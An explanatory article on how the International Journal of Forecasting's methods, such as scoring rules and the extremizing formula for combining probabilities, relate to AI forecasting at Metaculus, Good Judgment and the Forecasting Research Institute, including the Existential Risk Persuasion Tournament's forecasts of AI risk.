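# The International Journal of Forecasting and AI forecasting at the Forecasting Research Institute, Metaculus and Good Judgment

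## The journal, the forecasting organisations and the terms they share

The International Journal of Forecasting (IJF) is the main academic journal on forecasting. It began in 1985, and Elsevier publishes it four times a year for the International Institute of Forecasters. Most of its papers are about statistical methods for predicting quantities such as inflation, mortality or share price volatility. A minority are about judgmental forecasting, in which the forecasts come from people's judgment rather than a statistical model.

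Forecasts about artificial intelligence are mostly judgmental, because there is no long record of data on events that have never happened. Metaculus, Good Judgment and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) collect such forecasts from the public, from specialists and from people with strong forecasting records. They must decide how to ask for a probability (elicitation), how to combine many people's answers into one (aggregation) and how to score the answers afterwards. Academics have studied these methods for decades and published some of that research in the IJF but much of it elsewhere, so how much the journal has influenced the organisations is an open question.

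### What the journal prints

The Institute lists nineteen topics for the journal, including technological forecasting, where a paper on AI progress would most naturally fall, and judgmental and psychological aspects of forecasting. The economics index RePEc, on its page *Contact information of Elsevier*, shows 21 papers in the second issue of 2026, on subjects that include the oil market, football matches and electoral violence. Judging by their titles, only two are about how people form forecasts. One is on households' predictions of inflation, and the other is on anchoring, the habit of staying too close to a starting number.

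The journal sometimes devotes most of an issue to judgment. In 2025 Robert Fildes and four co-editors put together a special issue on it, with papers on training forecasters, identifying good ones by the coherence of their probabilities, and comparing people with large language models. The issue also contains FRI's paper on its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT).

### The M-competitions

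MDWiki's *International Journal of Forecasting* lists Spyros Makridakis as the journal's first editor. The M-competitions are named after his initial and grew out of a dispute. In 1979 Makridakis and Michèle Hibon compared forecasting methods on 111 time series (runs of past values of one quantity, such as monthly sales) and told the Royal Statistical Society that simple methods did well against sophisticated ones. Several statisticians in the audience did not believe it. Hyndman's *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions* recounts that one of them blamed the result on the pair's lack of skill with the harder methods.

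Makridakis and Hibon replied with a contest on 1,001 series, to which other people could submit forecasts. According to *The future of forecasting competitions* (Makridakis, Fry and colleagues, 2021), it had only seven participants, all of whom the organiser knew and had invited by telephone or post. The results appeared in 1982 in a different journal, the Journal of Forecasting, three years before the IJF existed.

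The contest largely confirmed the 1979 study. Complex methods did not necessarily beat simple ones, and a combination of several methods was on average more accurate than the individual methods in it. The ranking of methods also changed with the measure of error and with how far ahead the forecasts were made. Combining helps because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the true figure is 105 and two forecasters say 100 and 112, they miss by 5 and 7, but their average, 106, misses by only 1. If both had guessed too low, their average would have been just as accurate as the typical forecaster.

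The statistician Paul Newbold argued in 1983 against using a single competition to settle such a complex issue, according to the organisers' own page, MOFC's *M1 competition*. The later contests partly support his view. Simple methods remained competitive until the fourth competition, in 2018, which used 100,000 series. Makridakis and colleagues write that more sophisticated methods won that competition and the fifth, some of them by learning from many series at once. Combining forecasts helped in every contest, so the famous lesson about averages has lasted better than the one about simplicity.

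The competitions also made naive benchmarks a normal part of the field. A naive benchmark is a forecast from a trivial rule, such as "no change" or "the trend continues", and a method that cannot beat it adds nothing. Rob Hyndman, who edited the IJF from 2005 to 2018, wrote in *A forecast ensemble benchmark* (2018) that every week he received papers whose new methods failed to beat even the simplest benchmark, and that he rejected them without review.

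Experienced people can fail the test. In the sixth competition, participants estimated the probability that each of a set of financial assets would rank in each fifth by returns. The benchmark gave every fifth a probability of 20%. *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023), by Makridakis and colleagues, reports that the participants could not significantly outperform it.

All this was fairly separate from the forecasting of political or technological events. Makridakis and colleagues compare the designs of seventeen major contests, of which only the second M-competition took judgmental forecasts. They mention Good Judgment as an example of what to do when no data exist, citing the question of whether humans will visit Mars before the end of 2030.

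### The organisations

The Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped to create, was one of five university teams that competed in a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded the tournament. Good Judgment won, and a company, Good Judgment Inc., continued its work commercially. On its *About us* page, IARPA credits the programme with launching "an entire industry of Superforecasting".

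"Superforecaster" originally meant someone in the top 2% of participants in the project's first year. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project found and used them. In its first two years, the tournament posed 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. After the first year, they put the 60 best performers into five elite teams of twelve. These teams beat every other group by a wide margin in the second year, when their members should have slipped back towards the average if their earlier success had been luck.

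Metaculus is an online platform that Anthony Aguirre, Greg Laughlin and Max Wainwright founded in 2015. Its users give probabilities, dates or ranges for future events, especially in science and technology. The site combines these forecasts into a "Community Prediction", a median that takes account of when people forecast.

FRI is a research organisation that Tetlock founded with Josh Rosenberg, now its chief executive, and others. It concentrates on three things that Rosenberg thinks prediction markets and platforms handle badly: events far in the future, the effects of possible policies, and the views of domain experts who would never sign up to a forecasting site. Domain experts are people chosen for their knowledge of a subject rather than their forecasting record. Besides the XPT, FRI runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey on AI that began in 2025.

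Epoch AI, by contrast, is a research group that gathers data on AI, such as benchmark results and costs. It also analyses surveys in which other people forecast AI's progress.

### Scoring a probability

To judge probability forecasts, an organiser needs a scoring rule, a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a number, because a forecast of 60% is not simply right or wrong once the outcome is known. Some formulas reward forecasters for reporting more extreme probabilities than they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a die roll where the score is the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Someone who believes that a six has a 17% chance scores 0.72 on average by reporting 17%, but 0.80 by reporting 5%.

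A proper scoring rule removes that temptation: forecasters do best, in expectation, by reporting what they believe. The two in common use are the Brier score and the log score. For a yes-or-no question the Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome written as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better. For one event and two forecasts, the scores are these:

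| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not happen | Log, event happens | Log, event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.51 | −0.92 |

An 80% forecast gets a better (lower) Brier score than a 60% forecast if the event happens, and a worse one if it doesn't. Which forecast is wiser depends on what the forecaster believes. Someone who believes the chance is 80% expects a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 from forecasting 80%, and 0.20 from forecasting 60%. Someone who believes the chance is 60% expects 0.24 from forecasting 60%, and 0.28 from forecasting 80%.

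Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes q and reports p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero exactly when p equals q. The second term is the uncertainty of the event itself. The expected log score, q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is likewise best when p equals q, where it is highest.

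The log score and the Brier score differ most for forecasts near certainty. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 on the log score if the event happens and loses a further 2.3 if it does not. On the Brier score, the same mistake raises the penalty only from 0.980 to 0.998. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens earns a log score of minus infinity, which Metaculus avoids by keeping yes-or-no forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%. The choice of rule therefore matters for questions about small chances of very large harms.

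Readers who compare published Brier scores also need to know which version each source uses. Mellers and colleagues add the squared gaps for both answers, "yes" and "no", so their scale runs from 0 to 2 and every yes-or-no score is double the one above. A 90% forecast of an event that happens scores 0.02 on their scale and 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale. On their scale, superforecasters' forecasts from a question's first week averaged 0.25 in the second year, against 0.46 for people who worked alone and without training.

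Neither rule came from the IJF. The Brier score dates from 1950, 35 years before the journal's first issue.

### From academic work to AI forecasts

Rosenberg gives a short history of the field in three stages, which he calls extremely simplified. First, Tetlock and colleagues established modern judgmental forecasting and showed, in largely academic work, that better forecasts on important topics were possible. Platforms then built on that work. Direct efforts to make forecasts useful to decision-makers, including FRI's, came last, mostly within the past few years.

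Rosenberg's account of who followed whom seems fair, though he runs one of the organisations in it and begins with his own co-founder. Statisticians had shown the value of combining forecasts well before Tetlock's tournament. The platforms also did not adopt every existing practice. Good Judgment ranked its forecasters by Brier score, while Metaculus bases all its scores on the logarithm. The last step, from a good forecast to a good decision, may also be harder than the account suggests. *The M6 forecasting competition* covers a contest in which participants both forecast and invested, and reports that the correlation between forecasting success and investment success was almost zero across all participants.

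"Largely academic" should not be read as "in the IJF", either. Several of the papers that made Good Judgment's name appeared in other journals:

- The experiments on training and teams came out in Psychological Science.
- *Forecasting Tournaments*, a 2014 account of how the project won, is in Current Directions in Psychological Science.
- *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) is in Perspectives on Psychological Science.
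- *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, is in Management Science. It compares prediction markets with polls of forecasters, using more than 2,400 participants and 261 events.

The IJF published one early paper from the project, *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014), by Satopää, Baron and colleagues, which presents a formula for combining probabilities. Another paper from the project, *Crowd Prediction Systems*, by Atanasov, Mellers, Tetlock and Jens Witkowski, is about which mix of crowd and system a manager should choose. It circulated as a working paper in 2016, and the journal published it in 2025.

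An AI forecast that seems to owe something to the IJF may be connected to it in any of four ways, some more significant than others. The most visible is publication in the journal. Published work has passed double-blind review, and under a July 2023 policy its authors must normally share their data and code. Publication is weak evidence that the journal influenced the work, because a study can be finished before it is submitted. The XPT, for example, took place in 2022, and its IJF paper appeared in 2025.

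A method taken from the journal is much stronger evidence, because it shows that the forecasters drew on the IJF and can be checked by finding a citation or the same formula in use. The formula of Satopää and colleagues is the obvious one to check.

Shared authors are easy to find, but they don't prove that a particular idea passed between the journal and the institute. Tetlock helped to create the Good Judgment Project, co-founded FRI and is an author of the 2014 formula paper and the XPT paper. He could easily have carried ideas between the journal and FRI, but he could equally have brought a particular idea from the psychology journals.

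Metaculus gives each forecast a "Baseline score", which is zero for a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the possible answers and positive for one who does better. The sixth M-competition also compared its participants with an even spread. The two may be unconnected, because Metaculus explains its score as a rescaled log score without mentioning the M-competitions, and two groups could easily have thought of comparing forecasts with chance separately.

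## Combining forecasts: a 2014 formula and its use in AI forecasting

Averaging three people's forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80% for the same event gives 70%. The formula that Satopää and colleagues published in the IJF in 2014 can give a probability much closer to 100%. It is hard to apply to the largest risks from AI because, for very small probabilities, the choice of method for combining forecasts can change the result more than a hundredfold.

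### How the formula works

The formula uses odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80% correspond to odds of 1.5, 2.33 and 4.

1. Take the geometric mean of the odds: multiply them together and take the nth root, where n is the number of forecasters. Here the product is 14 and its cube root is 2.41.
2. Raise the result to a power, a. With a = 1 it stays at 2.41, and with a = 2 it becomes 5.81.
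3. Turn the odds back into a probability by dividing them by one plus themselves. Odds of 2.41 give 70.7%, and odds of 5.81 give 85.3%.

If G is the geometric mean of the odds, the combined probability is Gᵃ/(1 + Gᵃ). Equivalently, one can average the logarithms of the forecasters' odds, called log odds, and multiply the average by a. An exponent above 1 moves the answer further towards 0 or 1, which forecasters call extremizing. In the example, extremizing produces a probability higher than any of the three forecasts, which no average can do.

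The formula uses odds because a geometric mean of probabilities is inconsistent, as a reader pointed out in a comment on *Aggregating forecasts*, a post by Jaime Sevilla, who later became director of Epoch AI. Suppose two people put the chance of rain at 80% and 99%. The geometric mean is 89%, but the geometric mean of their chances of no rain, 20% and 1%, is 4.5%, and the two results do not add up to 100%. Using the geometric mean of the odds gives a 95.2% chance of rain and a 4.8% chance of no rain, which do add up to 100%.

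### The evidence in the 2014 paper

Satopää and colleagues derived the formula from a model of how people arrive at probabilities. In the model, an event has a true probability, and each forecaster reports its log odds divided by a, plus a random error. Averaging many forecasts removes most of the error, and multiplying the average by a undoes the division. The exponent a measures how underconfident the forecasters are. If a is 2, forecasters will typically say 67% when the true probability is 80%.

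They tested the formula on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, whom the paper calls experts but who were participants in the Good Judgment Project. Sevilla's post lists some of the rival methods:

- the mean and the median of the probabilities
- the logarithmic opinion pool, a kind of geometric mean
- the beta-transformed linear opinion pool, which averages the probabilities and then pushes the average outwards along a fitted curve

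The new formula had a better Brier score than all of these. The exponent that gave the best score was somewhere between 1.161 and 3.921.

That range is very wide. For the three forecasts above, the lower end gives 73.5% and the upper end 96.9%. Sixty-nine events are too few to be conclusive, and Sevilla notes that the real forecasts did not follow the statistical distribution the model assumes. The formula may still be useful for reasons other than the ones that led its inventors to it, but the result shows only that some extremizing helped this group on these questions.

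Extremizing began outside the IJF. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, trace one version of it to 1978. Jonathan Baron, Tetlock and others published a paper on it in the journal *Decision Analysis* in 2014. An AI forecaster who extremizes could have learned it from any of these sources.

### Very small probabilities

Methods of combining forecasts that give similar results for ordinary events can give very different results for rare ones. The table compares the first set of forecasts with a second set, in which three people put the chance of a disaster at 0.1%, 1% and 20%.

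| Method | Forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80% | Forecasts of 0.1%, 1% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70% | 7.0% |
| Median | 70% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds (a = 1) | 70.7% | 1.3% |
| Extremized, a = 1.161 | 73.5% | 0.7% |
| Extremized, a = 2 | 85.3% | 0.02% |
| Extremized, a = 3.921 | 96.9% | 0.000005% |

For the disaster, most of the mean comes from the 20% forecast. The geometric mean of odds gives more influence to the 0.1% forecast, because the difference between 0.1% and 1% is about as large in log odds as the difference between 1% and 9%. Extremizing then lowers the combined figure again, on the assumption that it is too close to 50%. With a = 2, the result is nearly 400 times smaller than the mean.

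Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe often span a range like this, so the choice of method matters most for them. A government would probably act differently if told the risk was 7% rather than 0.02%, though both figures come from the same three people's estimates.

The 2014 test is little help in choosing between them. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 1.3% has a Brier score of 0.00017 and a forecast of 0.02% scores practically zero. An exponent chosen for its average Brier score on ordinary political questions can therefore be badly wrong for tiny probabilities without anyone noticing.

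### When extremizing is justified

Satopää himself soon criticised the reasoning behind the formula. With Pemantle and Ungar, he argued that it is implausible to treat forecasters as all measuring one true probability with independent errors. Forecasters differ mainly because they have, or use, different information, and how far to extremize depends on how much of it they share.

In his example with Pemantle and Ungar, a basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random and flips it, and it lands heads. The chance that it is the two-headed coin is now 2/3. Two forecasters who saw that flip will each say 2/3, and the best combined forecast is also 2/3. If each saw a different flip of the coin, and both flips were heads, they will still each say 2/3, but the best combined forecast is 4/5.

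In the IJF formula, the right exponent is 1 if the forecasters saw the same flip and 2 if they saw different flips. Nobody can tell from the forecasts alone which exponent is right. People who forecast AI risk have often read the same arguments, which is a reason to extremize their forecasts only a little, if at all.

The coin example also starts from a 50% chance, and the IJF formula can give the wrong answer when the starting chance is different. If everyone starts by giving some disaster a 1% chance, and two forecasters find separate evidence that leads each to say 2%, their combined evidence should raise the probability to about 4%. The formula with a = 2 instead lowers it to 0.04%, because it moves the forecast away from 50% rather than away from the starting 1%.

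In 2021, Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden proposed a method that avoids this mistake by extremizing away from a chosen baseline. Sevilla explained it that year in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*. In log odds, the combined forecast is the baseline plus d times the gap between the average forecast and the baseline. With a baseline of 1% and d = 2, the method gives the correct answer of 4% in the example.

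Neyman and Roughgarden also derived a value for d, which approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of forecasters grows. They assumed that each extra forecaster adds less new information than the one before. Under Sevilla's post, one of them explained that 1.73 is the best choice in the worst case, where an imaginary adversary who knows the method arranges the forecasters' information to make the method perform as badly as possible. He suspected that forecasts that agree closely need less extremizing, since the forecasters probably share more information.

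Sevilla had doubted extremizing because researchers chose the exponent after seeing the outcomes, so it might fit only the questions they had studied. A value from theory removes that worry, though he had to stretch the theory, which was about estimates of quantities, to cover log odds. He then tested it on 899 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus whose answers were known. These are the Brier scores:

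| Method | All forecasts equal | Recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Neyman and Roughgarden, baseline 50% | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| Neyman and Roughgarden, baseline 36% | 0.120 | 0.106 |

The last row overstates the method's performance, as Sevilla admits, because its 36% baseline is the share of these same questions that turned out "yes", which nobody could have known in advance. With the 50% baseline, the method still beat the mean, the median and the plain geometric mean, and it did as well as an exponent of 1.55 that Sevilla had fitted to the data. But giving more weight to recent forecasts improved every method by 0.013 to 0.016, more than extremizing from 50% did.

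Sevilla later recommended extremizing tentatively as a default. Neyman, who saw a draft, thought people should use data to choose the extremizing factor. There is no such data for AI catastrophe, and no agreed baseline.

### Outcomes that exclude each other

Even without extremizing, the geometric mean of odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose that a new AI system will come from company A, company B or neither. One forecaster gives these outcomes 80%, 10% and 10%, and another gives them 10%, 80% and 10%. The geometric mean of odds gives A 40%, B 40% and neither 10%, a total of 90%. Both forecasters put the chance of A or B at 90%, but the combined forecasts for A and B add up to 80%.

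The usual solution is to combine all the outcomes at once and rescale them to add up to 100%. But this raises "neither" to 15%, though both forecasters said 10%. If the question had treated "A or B" as one outcome, "neither" would have stayed at 10%. The result therefore depends on how finely someone divides the question, which is awkward for forecasts of when an AI milestone will arrive, because people may divide the time into years or decades.

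Averaging the probabilities avoids the problem, giving 45%, 45% and 10%. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* also gives a more direct argument for this method. Suppose two experts put the chance of something at 1% and 10%, and a listener has no idea which of them to trust. If one of them must be right and each is equally likely to be, the chance is 5.5%, the average of the two. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

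The main theoretical argument on the other side is that the geometric mean of odds handles new evidence consistently. If every forecaster learns the same fact and multiplies their odds by the same amount, the result is the same whether one combines the forecasts before or after the update. In *Aggregating forecasts*, Sevilla reports that Denis Allard and colleagues, who surveyed the methods, find this property compelling. But it supports only the plain version, because with a = 2, evidence that doubles everyone's odds quadruples the combined odds.

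I don't expect one method to suit every question, and researchers are still working on how to match methods to questions. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), which cites the IJF formula, is about fitting the method to the situation and the stakes.

### Sevilla, Epoch AI and Metaculus

Sevilla's posts are the clearest case of someone in AI forecasting drawing on the IJF paper, since he cites it, describes its formula and recommends a closely related one. But the posts are his personal advice on combining forecasts of any kind, and do not show that Epoch AI uses the formula in its work on AI timelines.

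For years, Metaculus used a method that looked similar. Alongside the Community Prediction, its recency-weighted median, it produced the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to people with good records and then extremized the result, as Metaculus put it, "to compensate for systematic human cognitive biases". That is close to the 2014 model, in which forecasters are too timid.

The resemblance does not show that Metaculus took the method from the IJF. Metaculus's algorithm was proprietary, so outsiders cannot compare the two formulas. In its FAQ, Metaculus credits Tetlock with the finding that combined forecasts could beat those of intelligence analysts, not with a formula. *Why Not More Excitement About Prediction Aggregation?* (2017) reports that Anthony Aguirre, the platform's co-founder, didn't think Tetlock had any "secret sauce".

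The Metaculus Prediction, the more elaborate forecast, was usually a little better than the Community Prediction. A commenter on *exploring metaculus community predictions* gives their Brier scores across all questions as 0.122 and 0.127, respectively, and adds that the gap can be larger for AI. For questions that resolved in 2021, the scores were 0.107 and 0.108.

*Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, by a Metaculus employee, compares top forecasters with the whole crowd on up to 1,033 questions, each with at least 50 forecasters. The median of the best 5 to 30 forecasters never clearly beat the median of everyone, but the Metaculus Prediction mostly did. He thought this was partly because it extremizes and partly because it gives good forecasters more weight without ignoring the rest, but he did not test the two separately.

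Metaculus nevertheless retired the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024 and now shows it only in a tool for comparing methods. It kept the Community Prediction, so its main forecasts about AI are medians that are not extremized.

### The AIA Forecaster

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system that the investment firm Bridgewater built from large language models. The system forecasts many kinds of events, so it is an example of forecasting by AI more than forecasting about AI. Several copies of a model research a question separately, another model examines their disagreements, and a final step extremizes the answer.

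The team extremizes because language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%. A model may give 60% when the evidence supports 85%, and the reinforcement learning that follows initial training is a likely cause. This reason fits the 2014 model better than the argument about different information, since copies of one language model presumably share much of their knowledge.

They take little from the IJF, though. Their equation for extremizing log odds comes from the Decision Analysis paper by Baron and colleagues, and the exponent, √3, comes from Neyman and Roughgarden. They cite the 2014 paper as an example of a correction that needs no training, which is slightly odd, because Satopää and colleagues fitted their formula's exponent to data.

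On one set of test questions, the average of the models' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140. Extremizing the average log odds improved the score to 0.1085, and averaging the probabilities first and then extremizing improved it to 0.1076. The team calls the second method Platt scaling, a standard correction in machine learning, and shows that both methods apply the same curve to different averages. They chose Platt scaling because it can also correct a single forecast, such as the one their supervising model produces.

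Extremizing also improved human forecasts. The best exponent on these questions was 1.72 for a group of superforecasters, almost exactly Neyman and Roughgarden's value, and 2.27 for the AI system. Alur and colleagues point out that extremizing helps only if the original forecast is on the correct side of 50%. If forecasters think a disaster is unlikely and it then happens, extremizing will have made their forecast worse.

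### Why medians suit forecasts of AI risk

FRI reports median forecasts of AI risk, including in the XPT, and the IJF formula would be hard to use instead. Nobody can fit its exponent to human extinction, because there are no past cases and nobody would survive to score the forecasts. An exponent fitted to political questions could lower the estimate by a factor of fifty or more, as in the disaster example, for reasons unrelated to AI.

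A median is also less affected by careless or extreme answers. People find it hard to tell a chance of one in ten thousand from one in a million, but the difference has a large effect on a geometric mean of odds. A single forecast of exactly zero makes that mean zero, whatever the other forecasts are. The plain mean is instead sensitive to high answers, since a few people who answer 50% or 90% can account for most of it. The median is also easy to explain, because half the group gave a higher number and half a lower one.

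However, a median does not reflect how strongly the minority disagrees. If the person who gave the disaster a 20% chance raises their forecast to 90%, the mean goes from 7% to 30% and the geometric mean of odds from 1.3% to 4.3%, but the median stays at 1%.

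## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: scoring forecasts of the distant future

From June to October 2022, FRI brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and to try to change each other's minds. Eighty-nine were superforecasters and 80 were experts on such threats. Seventy-two superforecasters and 39 experts finished, so the dropout rates were 19% and 51%. Some summaries swap the 89 and the 80, but the swapped numbers don't fit those rates.

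Some questions were about the next two years and others were about 2100, so the organisers needed a way to reward good forecasts of events that few participants would live to see.

### Paying for persuasion

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) describes bonuses for people who wrote persuasive explanations and predicted other participants' forecasts well.

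Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed the plan behind this in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They wanted to reward arguments that made other people more accurate, so they proposed measuring how much a reader's Brier score improves after reading an explanation. Suppose an argument moves a reader from 30% to 50%. If the event happens, the reader's squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.25 and the argument earns 0.24. If it doesn't happen, the error rises from 0.09 to 0.25 and the argument loses 0.16.

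That formula needs a known outcome, which a question about 2100 does not have. For those questions, the plan relies on reciprocal scoring.

### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting another skilled group's median forecast. It works like this:

1. The organisers choose people with excellent forecasting records and divide them at random into two teams.
2. Each person forecasts the event, such as the death toll from engineered pandemics over the next 25 years, and predicts the other team's median forecast.
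3. The organisers compare each prediction with the other team's actual median. The smaller the squared gap, the larger the prize.

Forecasters get their scores within days. If both teams are careful and have similar information, the best way to guess the other team's answer is to work out the right answer.

The danger is that people can also win by agreeing on a bad answer. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must predict deaths from pandemics over the next century. Each can say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same number.

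This game has three equilibria in which everyone wins, one for each number. In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. If Bob and Charlie will say zero, Anna gains nothing by doing the research, because answering 500 million would lose her the prize.

Karger and colleagues rule out the two bad equilibria by assuming that at least one forecaster, say Anna, always does the serious work, and that everyone who does it reaches the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by working as hard as Anna.

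The argument is weaker for the real method, in which the target is a team's median. Anna cannot move the median of fifty people by being diligent on her own, so a lazy answer can still score best if everyone expects it. Reciprocal scoring works only if most forecasters are diligent, or at least believe that the others are.

The plan has practical precautions against four ways in which this could fail:

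- Forecasters may guess from stereotypes, for example by assuming that the other team exaggerates the danger of biological war. Using superforecasters should help, since each team knows that the other has a reputation for accuracy.
- Someone with rare information may ignore it because the other team won't have it. Large teams make this less likely. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.
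- People may be lazy, so the organisers require visible contributions to team debates and hold competitions for the best explanations.
- Friends on different teams may agree on their answers in advance. Anonymous membership, monitoring and extra teams make that harder.

### The mathematics of the incentive

A more formal model in the same paper shows why a prize for matching other people need not distort forecasts. Let θ be the best possible forecast, f the forecast someone submits and f̄ the average of everyone else's. The forecaster tries to maximise

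U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e).

Here α is how much she cares about the truth for its own sake, π is the size of the prize, and C(e) is the burden of her effort, e. Effort gives her a clue about θ that is right on average and has a variance of 1/e, so more effort makes the clue more precise.

Her best forecast is a weighted average of her estimates of θ, with weight α/(α + π), and f̄, with weight π/(α + π). In the model, everyone's clue is right on average and nobody knows anything before receiving one. Her own clue is therefore her best estimate of both quantities, so she reports it whatever the weights are. A larger prize makes her work harder, but she still reports her clue.

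The result depends on forecasters having no common starting point. If they have all seen the same published estimate, they will expect each other to stay near it, and a larger prize will make them rely on it more. The XPT's background material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts of the risk, four of which were 5%.

Karger and colleagues accept that two teams may agree because they share a misconception. Their main evidence for reciprocal scoring is a 2021 working paper by Karger, Tetlock and others, in which predictions of other people's forecasts were often as accurate as direct forecasts of events. Those events were close enough to check, and nobody has tested the method over 75 years.

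### The forecasts for 2100

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. These are the median forecasts:

| Outcome by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

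The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups were much closer on nuclear war. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that participants also disagreed significantly less about near-term AI developments than about AI risks.

The superforecasters also showed some concern about AI. When FRI asked how to spend another $10,000 on reducing existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters more than quadrupled their forecast of extinction from AI when they assumed very advanced AI would arrive by 2070.

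These medians come from an unusual sample. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common. Experts willing to spend months debating existential risks may also be more worried about them than their colleagues are.

The wording of questions can matter even more. When FRI separately surveyed the public, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% in one version and 1 in 15 million in another, which asked for odds instead of a percentage and gave different examples of probabilities. In a comment on the announcement, an FRI employee guessed that the effect was smaller in the tournament, because most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the public's answers differed by a factor of 750,000, and even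 a tiny fraction of that effect could exceed the eightfold gap between experts and superforecasters.

FRI also found that the people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities for every kind of catastrophe and extinction. If reciprocal scoring identifies good judges of the distant future, this is a reason to prefer the lower probabilities. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone with a conventional view will predict the median well without special insight.

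### Why so few people changed their minds

The two sides argued for four months with money at stake, yet neither persuaded the other much. In the tournament's IJF article, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence carefully. They think it more likely that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong.

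As support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

The first finding has another explanation, because someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses human abilities should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The second finding is better evidence of bias, but it shows only that these people misjudged their fellow participants, who may themselves have been wrong about AI.

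Participants who commented on FRI's announcement had more mundane explanations. One often waited over a week for feedback and had forgotten his own reasoning by the time it came. He had about a dozen teammates, most of them anonymous, and many of their notes seemed hasty. Another said that discussion in comment threads had never changed his mind about anything so complex, and he wanted to set up calls. A tournament with smaller teams and live conversation might have produced more agreement, so the XPT is only weak evidence that the disagreement cannot be resolved.

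### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, FRI knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. It gives the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the outcomes of three tests of language models and of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

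| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, though they also gave each result less than a 50% chance. Anyone who underestimated language models in general would probably do badly on all four, so they are not independent tests of the forecasters.

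An earlier contest had a similar outcome. Between 2021 and 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores, including on MATH. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters from Hypermind, a forecasting company, underestimated progress the most, and did so again in the second year, when machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved. The Metaculus crowd was among the best calibrated, so a lack of specialist credentials does not fully explain the superforecasters' errors.

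The experts' advantage disappeared once FRI counted every subject. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, especially the experts. The experts expected direct air capture to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but it removed only 0.01 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

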